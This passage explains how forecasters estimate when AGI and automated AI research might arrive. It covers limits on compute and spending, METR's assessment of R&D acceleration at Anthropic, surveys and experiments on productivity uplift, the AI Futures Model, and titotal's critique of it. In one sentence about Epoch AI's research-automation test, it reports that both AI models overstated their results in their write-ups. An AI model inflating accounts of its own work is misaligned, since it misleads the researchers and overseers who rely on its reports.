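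A forecaster still has to decide what the present rate is. According to Wiblin, the index rose steadily from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI got the best fit from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them. Several accelerating curves fitted the individual measures about as well. The two lines would mean that one invention raised the rate once and that it is now constant, while any of the curves would mean that it is still rising. A forecaster can't tell which is right from the fit alone, and so has to look at what causes the progress.

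### What the trend depends on

Steady progress has taken rapidly growing effort, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Each year AI companies have used more computing power, money, electricity, data and researchers than the year before. If each year's worth of progress takes twice as much effort as the last, a company that doubles its effort keeps its pace, but one that raises its effort by half makes only three quarters of a year's progress in the next year. The present rate will hold only if the inputs keep growing about as fast as they have and the returns to them don't fall faster than they have. In August 2025, METR (2025) called the pace of investment "potentially unsustainable".

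Money is the limit whose timing is easiest to estimate. Wiblin says that the world's supply of computing power is tripling every year, and puts the industry's capital spending in 2026 at about $600 billion. Over the past decade, the price of a unit of computing power fell by about 30% a year. If that continued, tripling the amount bought would multiply spending by 2.1 each year (3 × 0.7). But prices have stopped falling. The rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December and July. At constant prices, spending would triple every year.

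| Year | Spending if prices fall 30% a year | Spending if prices stay level |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.6 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.6 trillion | $5.4 trillion |
| 2029 | $5.6 trillion | $16 trillion |
| 2030 | $12 trillion | $49 trillion |

World output is about $120 trillion a year, and about a quarter of it goes to investment of all kinds. If computing power keeps tripling, AI would need roughly a tenth of world output by 2029 or 2030. The tripling probably can't continue for much longer than that unless AI has enlarged the economy by then.

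Investors could lose patience sooner. Wiblin estimates that data centres costing $600 billion must bring in about that much revenue every year, because the chips wear out. In July he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of more than $200 billion by December. Anthropic's sales were then growing so fast that a naive extrapolation had them matching world output in early 2028. But Fortune reported in November 2026 (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*) that quarterly growth had dropped from about 144% to about 47%. Even 47% a quarter is 4.7-fold a year, which is faster than spending grows in either column of the table. Anthropic depends on that growth continuing, because it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, or thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

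Chip factories may become a limit at about the same time. The number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year, according to Wiblin. The rest of the tripling has to come from better chips and from factories that switch from other products to AI chips. If AI already took a quarter of advanced production, its share could double only twice more.

A rough calculation for electricity gives a similar date. If each year computing power triples and chips do 40% more work per watt, demand for power slightly more than doubles annually. An industry that draws 30 gigawatts today would then need nearly 300 in three years, compared with the average of about 500 that the United States uses now.

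Data and staff already grow slowly. A year's new books and papers add little to the stock of human writing that companies have trained on. Cotra notes that the number of human researchers is growing at about its old rate. A lasting acceleration therefore needs another source of labour.

None of these limits clearly takes effect before 2028. A forecaster who accepts these limits should therefore give each of the next few years a higher chance of AGI than each year after about 2030, when the inputs can no longer grow as fast. Toby Ord adds that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need further conceptual breakthroughs.

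### Gains that companies can make only once

A trend can also slow because part of it came from a one-time gain, and the main candidate is the scaling up of reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power for training a model, a company can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. When its share is 10%, the next tenfold increase almost doubles the total, and when its share is 50%, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five. Once reinforcement learning uses most of the computing power, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

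*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January revision, predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of spending. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. In November 2026 they were still growing at that rate, doubling every 3.6 months. The slowdown had not come by then, but the prediction also covers 2027.

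Companies can also let a model use more computing power on each question. This raises scores quickly but makes every answer more expensive, and customers stop paying once a person would be cheaper. Wiblin concludes that such spending contributed less to recent progress than many people had believed. If so, progress will slow less when that spending levels off.

Weak transfer from checkable tasks to other work could matter more than either, and there is no obvious date when it would take effect. Wiblin calls the density of feedback perhaps the best predictor of where AI will improve fastest. In Ord's example, a model that learned to run a café by the trial and error that works for coding would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. As AI takes over coding inside the AI companies, more of the work left for their staff has slow or unclear feedback. The benchmark trend could then continue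 unchanged while the expected date for AGI moved later, and the poor results on METR's judgment tasks are some evidence for this.

### Ord's list of common errors

In a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Ord listed fourteen mistakes that he often sees people make about timelines. Eight concern what AI can do and how far a trend can be trusted:

- They treat AI research as steady hill-climbing, when it may also need rare new ideas.
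- They treat it as programming, although researchers also have to choose experiments, notice conceptual problems and invent new designs.
- They take the current benchmark for the last one, when there could be one more layer of ability to master, or ten.
- They extend a trend that has no clear finish line.
- They assume that the inputs will keep growing at the same rate.
- They expect all capabilities to arrive together.
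- They confuse intelligence with capability. A brilliant new graduate can't run Apple, and Ord thinks a superintelligence could need anything from six months to 20 years to match senior people, depending on the job.
- They trust a model because it sounds impressive. Ord expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation with the best models.

The other six are mistakes in stating or using a forecast. People forecast what could happen instead of what will, give a single date without a range, use the same word for different events, and dismiss experts who disagree. Some treat uncertainty as a reason to carry on as usual, and some choose the plan they would regret least over the one that would do the most good.

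Most of the first eight mistakes make AGI look closer than it is, which fits Ord's fairly late median of 2038. Forecasters also make mistakes that make AGI look further away. For example, anyone who took each new obstacle since 2022 as the end of the trend would have been wrong every time. We also don't know whether AI research is mostly hill-climbing. If it is, AI could speed it up a great deal before anyone needs another rare idea.

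### Reasons to expect a speed-up

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations. The score could be a fluke. Anthropic could have increased its training compute unusually sharply, which would bring future progress forward without speeding up later progress. The model could have learned general skills of planning and correcting errors, so that an AI that can do tasks lasting several weeks would soon do tasks lasting several months. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Later models would fall back towards the earlier trend under the first two explanations and rise further above it under the last two. Todd thought the first two more plausible.

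One model isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, from about 12 hours to 87. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend line, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only one point above. Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, so its score doesn't disprove that frontier progress has sped up, but a forecaster who had based a new trend on Mythos Preview alone would have expected much more from the next release.

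Productivity is harder to measure than test scores. In February, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and the average estimate for Mythos Preview was four times. Todd doubts these figures because METR had earlier found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview was 1.6 times. Todd calculates that this would make AI progress as a whole only 1.2 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

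Experiments can measure how much AI speeds up research without relying on self-reports. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot from 30 November, randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The gain over working without AI could be larger, since both groups used AI. But the task favours AI because a script's running time is easy to check.

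### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that progress has already sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

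Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it relies on donations, though AI companies let it use their models for free.

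METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement supporting this conclusion is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
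| Growth of the AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth when METR includes all developers' models | 1.4 |

The differences between these rows matter for a forecast because progress that would have taken 24 months at the earlier rate takes about 13 months at 1.9 times that rate, 17 months at 1.4 times and 22 months at 1.1 times. METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, in which case part of the rise is only the scores catching up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

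The 1.9 also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue for a single step up at Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate. But he thinks the internal models rule this out because they have kept improving since then.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this guess to mean that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR thought that other causes had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people,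 though researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one team member a job, which that person declined, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed the person's work.

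Much therefore depends on METR's judgment, and METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

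Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI makes them more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. When both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

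Forecasts need to distinguish acceleration that comes from AI labour alone from acceleration that also needs matching growth in compute, because the second kind will run into limits on money and chips and the first may not. This matters even if AI also deserves credit for the extra compute because it made the purchase worthwhile. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that compute growth has not accelerated, and concludes that the extra labour has already produced a speed-up that would be impossible if strong versions of the bottleneck argument were right. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Figures for Anthropic's R&D compute over the past year would help to decide between Tadepalli and Davidson.

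### How much research AI can do without people

METR studied a company in which people direct the research and AI does a growing part of the work, while Epoch AI tested how well AI does research without people. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026) reports that two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent such methods.

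This evidence covers only one method and a handful of models, and Anthropic's internal models in October were probably stronger than the two that had not seen the answer. Still, the result fits METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions by itself. Fable 5 achieved almost nothing in the test where it had to find a new method, but in the other kind of test it nearly halved the time people needed to speed up a script. AI can evidently accelerate research considerably before it can invent methods, but the acceleration may level off once the human part of the work takes up most of the time.

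OpenAI published figures on everyday research work on 18 November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

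The doubling in seven months is impressive, but a 46% success rate suggests a smaller effect than METR found at Anthropic. If a researcher's work consisted entirely of such tasks and checking took no time, handing over 46% of it would let that person do 1.85 times as much (1 divided by 0.54). Overall progress would rise by less, because it also depends on computing power. The true gain could be lower, since people have to find and repair the failures, or higher, since agents can run in parallel and try things that nobody had time for. The success rate also depends on what researchers choose to hand over, so it will understate progress if they assign harder tasks as the models improve.

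### Signs that the trend is bending

A forecaster can decide in advance which observations would change the assumed rate. One release isn't enough, as Mythos Preview showed, so the signs below need several models or several quarters of data. A flat score may only mean that a test has become too easy. Companies may also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to do on 12 September, and that wouldn't be evidence of technical limits. Todd suggested some of these signs in the spring. The numerical thresholds are rough.

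| What to watch | Trend bending upwards | Trend bending downwards |
|---|---|---|
| Capability indexes | Three or four leading models in a row land above the line, and the rate for all developers rises from 1.4 towards 2 | New models fall back to the line from before October 2025 |
| Time horizon | It doubles in under three months for a year | The doubling time returns to six or seven months |
| Reinforcement learning | Gains continue after it takes most of the training budget | Gains shrink to match growth in the whole budget |
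| Inventing methods | A model that has not seen the human method achieves most of its gain | New models still achieve less than a fifth |
| Research tasks inside companies | Success passes 80% on two-to-four-hour tasks and rises on week-long ones | Success stalls near half, or rises only where a program can check the answer |
| Controlled experiments on productivity | Each new model brings a larger speed-up, including on open-ended projects | The speed-up stops growing from one model to the next |
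| Money | Revenue grows faster than spending on data centres | Companies cancel data centres or struggle to borrow |
| Price of computing power | Rents rise while supply is still tripling, because AI labour is worth more | Rents rise because supply has stopped growing, or fall because demand has |

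## Modelling how AI speeds up its own development

Developers built most of the AI systems on METR's trend line with little help from AI. If AI does much of the research behind the next ones, a straight line through past results will give dates that are too late, unless money or chips run short first. Accounting for both possibilities requires a forecasting model in which the pace of progress depends on how capable AI already is and on what companies put into research. The most detailed public one is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and has revised several times since.

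The model measures AI progress against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading AI, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. Lifland explained in the AXRP interview that a trend over time breaks when growth in the inputs speeds up or slows down, but the link between inputs and ability may still hold.

The growth rates in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, show how much this matters. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If the time horizon now doubles every four months, each doubling requires a 2.35-fold increase in effective compute. The table keeps that requirement fixed and changes the inputs.

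| What changes | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13-fold | 4 months |
| Computing power grows only 25% a year | 6-fold | 5.6 months |
| AI doubles the pace of software progress | 65-fold | 2.5 months |
| Both | 31-fold | 3 months |

### Coding, research judgment and the feedback between them

The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human engineers. The model divides coding into many tasks of different difficulty. As effective compute rises, the share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve, and people move to the tasks that remain. If AI did its share instantly and no task could substitute for another, the speed-up would be 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share. Automating half the work would double a team's output, while automating 90% would multiply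 it by 10 and 95% by 20, so most of the gain comes near the end. The S-curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, because otherwise a few tasks would always need people and the AC would never arrive. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

Faster coding speeds up AI progress by much less than it speeds up coding. Adding coders in parallel has diminishing returns, so that four times as much coding labour is worth about as much as the same team working twice as fast. Experiments also need computing power, and improvements get harder to find, which the model expresses as

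growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / S^β

where S is the efficiency already reached and β sets how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0.5 and efficiency rises fivefold in a year, researchers need 2.2 times as much effort (the square root of 5) the next year just to keep the same pace. A single lasting boost from AI would therefore speed up progress for a while and then fade. For progress to keep accelerating, the boost has to keep growing.

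The second stage is about research taste, AI researchers' term for skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the December version, a one-in-a-thousand researcher got 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median one. As effective compute rises, AI's taste improves relative to human researchers, and AI replaces those it surpasses. It adds little while it surpasses only the weakest researchers, but much more once it surpasses the best. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

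This part of the model has little data behind it. In August, Lifland raised his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves, partly because of an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers. The model also extends the human scale far beyond any human. In the model, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would be 50 times as good at picking experiments, and Kwa said he had no idea whether that was right.

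In the third stage, AI does all the research. Each time software efficiency doubles, the next doubling takes 2^β times as much research effort, but better judgment also makes each experiment 2^m times as productive. If m is larger than β, judgment improves faster than research gets harder, so each doubling comes sooner than the last, even with no extra computing power.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether each doubling of AI's effect on research takes more or less time than the last. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so if the first took six months, ten would take 19 months. With Lifland's median inputs in December 2025, improvements in AI's research judgment, or "taste", would on their own make each doubling take 20% longer than the last. Starting from the same six months, ten would then take 13 years, though growth in computing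 power would shorten that. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling took less time than the last. Using a separate model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of acceleration after full automation at about 60%. They based this mainly on how fast software has become more efficient, whereas the AI Futures Project relies on estimates of taste.

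Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the AC and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production and on the wider economy.

### A version with three inputs

For the AC alone, a much simpler calculation gives a similar date. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of 16 August 2026 uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so AI's contribution is uplift minus 1, and the authors expect that quantity to grow exponentially:

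months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

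| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 1.5 | 5.25 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift now is 3 | 3.25 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 4.25 | 30 | February 2029 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | Early 2030 |
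| AC needs an uplift of 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5 | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time matters most, because it multiplies everything else. Each month added to it delays the AC by more than four months, and doubling the estimate delays the AC by 21 months. The level that counts as an AC matters least. The full model's median for that level is 32, which Kokotajlo rounded down to 20, and the difference changes the AC's arrival date by less than four months.

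Changes in present uplift affect the forecast a lot when uplift is near 1, but only modestly when it is around 2. If AI makes engineers 20% faster rather than 4% faster, its contribution in the formula is five times as large and the AC arrives almost a year earlier, even though an employer would hardly notice the difference.

### From uncertain inputs to an arrival distribution

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so a forecaster gives each one a spread of values. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a program draws one value from each spread, calculates an arrival date for the AC, and repeats this thousands of times. The estimated probability that the AC arrives by the end of 2028 is the share of runs in which it does.

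A forecaster can do the calculation by hand if two of the inputs have only three possible values each. Suppose they give a doubling time of 5 months a 50% chance, and 3.5 and 7 months a 25% chance each. They also give a present uplift of 2 a 50% chance, and 1.5 and 3 a 25% chance each, and treat the two inputs as independent. The AC still needs an uplift of 20. Each cell shows the months until the AC arrives and the probability of that combination.

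| | Uplift now 1.5 | Uplift now 2 | Uplift now 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 18 (6.25%) | 15 (12.5%) | 11 (6.25%) |
| Doubling time 5 months | 26 (12.5%) | 21 (25%) | 16 (12.5%) |
| Doubling time 7 months | 37 (6.25%) | 30 (12.5%) | 23 (6.25%) |

Sorting the nine results by date and adding up their probabilities gives the arrival distribution. The median is still May 2028, with a p10 of November 2027 and a p90 of February 2029. Three of the combinations take 16 months or less, and their probabilities add up to a 31% chance of an AC by the end of 2027.

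The full model does this with 33 parameters, some of which are correlated. In runs where coding ability improves quickly, research taste usually does too, so early arrival tends to come with a fast third stage. Among Lifland's December runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, 35% had doublings that sped up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model, compared with 17% of all runs.

Simulation shows the effect of uncertain inputs only. If the equations are wrong, every run is wrong in the same way, and the authors correct for this by judgment. Halstead's runs gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he thought too confident and cut to 60% and 80%. These were the three authors' adjusted forecasts for the AC in August:

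| | p10 | Median | p90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date from his three-input calculation. In the full model, uplift grows faster than exponentially as AI automates the last coding tasks. He also moved the result another month earlier because events were running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

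### What staff say about their own speed

Kokotajlo's doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore grew from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But the last survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was several months ahead of Anthropic's trend. Dating that survey to when the trend would have produced such a model gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 5, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought growth felt slower.

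He argues that even if staff exaggerate, the growth rate is right as long as they exaggerate equally each time. These surveys may not meet that condition. According to METR (2026), the ones for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Mythos Preview was a Slack poll of 130. Part of the rise could come from the change in respondents and setting. The starting figure is also so close to 1 that a small error in it greatly changes the estimated growth rate. If the true uplift was 1.5 at the start and 4 at the end, AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) doubled only 2.6 times.

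METR ran a more careful survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. These differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but is of little use. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the question.

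On one of the value questions, the median answers were 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. The first two figures imply a doubling time of about 7 months, from which the three-input formula gives an AC in August 2028. The forecast for 2027 implies a doubling time of 20 months and an AC in 2033. The respondents did not expect the growth that Kokotajlo's date depends on, though this may be only because they do not think in exponentials.

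Most respondents also worked outside AI companies, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge their gains from AI, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

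### What happened when METR took the AI away

An experiment can measure AI's effect on work speed without relying on people's impressions. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they intended to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

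Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated its experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten developers from the first study (interval: a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (interval: a 15% cut to a 9% increase). These cuts correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04. Neither is clearly different from no effect.

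By then, though, many developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which is a tenfold speed-up. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who left an agent running while they worked on something else couldn't say how long each task had taken.

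METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and Kokotajlo uses 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reweighted the results towards the tasks and developers that seemed to gain most. With values chosen to favour a high speed-up, the estimate rose to about 20%. The experiment thus gives little direct support for an uplift of 2, but it doesn't rule one out, because reweighting can't recover tasks that nobody submitted.

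### What the amount of code implies

Kwa used growth in code output, which can be measured without surveys or volunteers, to estimate how much more research people get done with AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In the simplest economic model, if people divide their time sensibly, a researcher's output is multiplied by M^b, where M is the factor by which code output grew and b is the share of time spent on coding before AI. With M at 8 and b at one half, researcher uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

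The result barely depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. Across a wide range of assumptions, the result stays between 2.75 and 2.91. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, it fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

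The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI writes longer programs for the same job, and people now ask for tools they wouldn't have written themselves. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines with AI. If that applied at Anthropic, Kwa's estimate would fall to about 2. His colleague Nate Rush suggested dividing the increase in code by 1.5 to account for length, and by another 2 to account for code of very little value. That leaves a 2.7-fold increase, which gives an uplift of 1.6 by the simplest formula. Kwa's own best guess is 2.5, but this counts only AI's help with code, so the total could be higher.

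This is uplift for researchers, but the three-input formula uses uplift for coding. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, each hour of coding produces eight times as much code, or 4.4 times as much after a discount for length. Starting from a coding uplift of 4.4 instead of 2 would bring the AC forward by almost nine months, to August 2027. Overall progress speeds up by less than either uplift. By Greenblatt's formula, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast.

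An uplift of 2 is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for August 2026. It is lower than the estimates from staff and code, and higher than the experimental results. The forecast date depends more on the doubling time, which has much weaker support.

### Three ways to place the AC

The full model requires the level of effective compute at which an AC becomes possible, and its authors estimate this in three ways. Their original method uses the time horizon, and they have to guess the horizon an AC would have because nobody can measure it. The AI Futures Project reported that in early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his guess from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at the four-month doubling time he had just adopted in place of 5.5 months. The lower guess was part of the reason his median for the AC moved from late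 2029 to mid-2028.

The second method is based on coding uplift. The authors specify its present level and growth rate, and the model calculates the effective compute needed for full automation. They give this method the most weight because they are more confident about how much uplift an AC implies, and because they think growth in uplift is closer to exponential than growth in time horizons.

The third is revenue. The leading company's annual revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecast assumes that revenue growth will slow, and uses the present rate of five to seven times a year. The last step is a guess at the company's revenue when it first has an AC.

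Each author weights the three methods, and the program mixes the results accordingly. In August, all three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is only weak support, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods and they share the rest of the model, including its forecasts of computing power. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit that they may still have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before he chose his inputs.

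### titotal's criticism and the authors' changes

The best-known criticism concerns the earlier model that Lifland and Jurkovic published with *AI 2027*. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through its code and objected above all to its treatment of time horizons. The two forecasters had given roughly 40–45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

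4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting length. Lifland's target was a horizon of ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours. This curve reaches that target in 37 months from a horizon of 15 minutes, and in 45 months from 15 nanoseconds. Starting with a horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the forecast by only eight months, whereas with steady doubling it would add more than 13 years. The assumed curve largely determined the forecast date, and the original model included no uncertainty in the 10% figure.

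The data couldn't justify the choice either. METR had measured 11 models by then, and titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to them about equally well. One curve reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, when the other was still at a few months.

titotal also found faults in the feedback from AI to research. Run backwards, the equations implied that research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated AI's contribution at 3–30%. The write-up described fitting a curve to a benchmark called RE-Bench, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had picked themselves. And a graph that the team shared as the *AI 2027* trajectory had not come from the model.

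Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for pointing out errors and agreed to fix several of them. They maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was still a serious possibility and that no better model existed. They first said the criticism would not change their median forecasts much, but later said it might. An updated version of the model used a range of values for the rate of acceleration and pushed Lifland's dates about two years later.

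The December 2025 model went much further. With Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

- Two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out diminishing returns, so that a lasting twofold boost from AI doubled the pace of progress for ever. A bug had also made AI's early contribution too large.
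- One year came from new estimates, mainly of how time horizons grow.
- One year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- One year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.

Most of the delay thus came from the feedback and the inputs to research. The authors kept the accelerating time horizon, and Lifland has become more convinced of it. He told AXRP that he now puts 90% on some acceleration relative to effective compute, up from 45%, though part of that 90% covers very slight acceleration. He argues that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of every length, and that its horizon will then have no limit. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks.

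The argument is plausible for the end of the curve, but it doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend, and Lifland set the rate largely by intuition. He calls the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations. In December, Kokotajlo found that assuming a plain exponential delayed his AC forecast by five years, to 2034. Kwa reports that changing this one parameter could move the AC forecast from 2028 to 2049.

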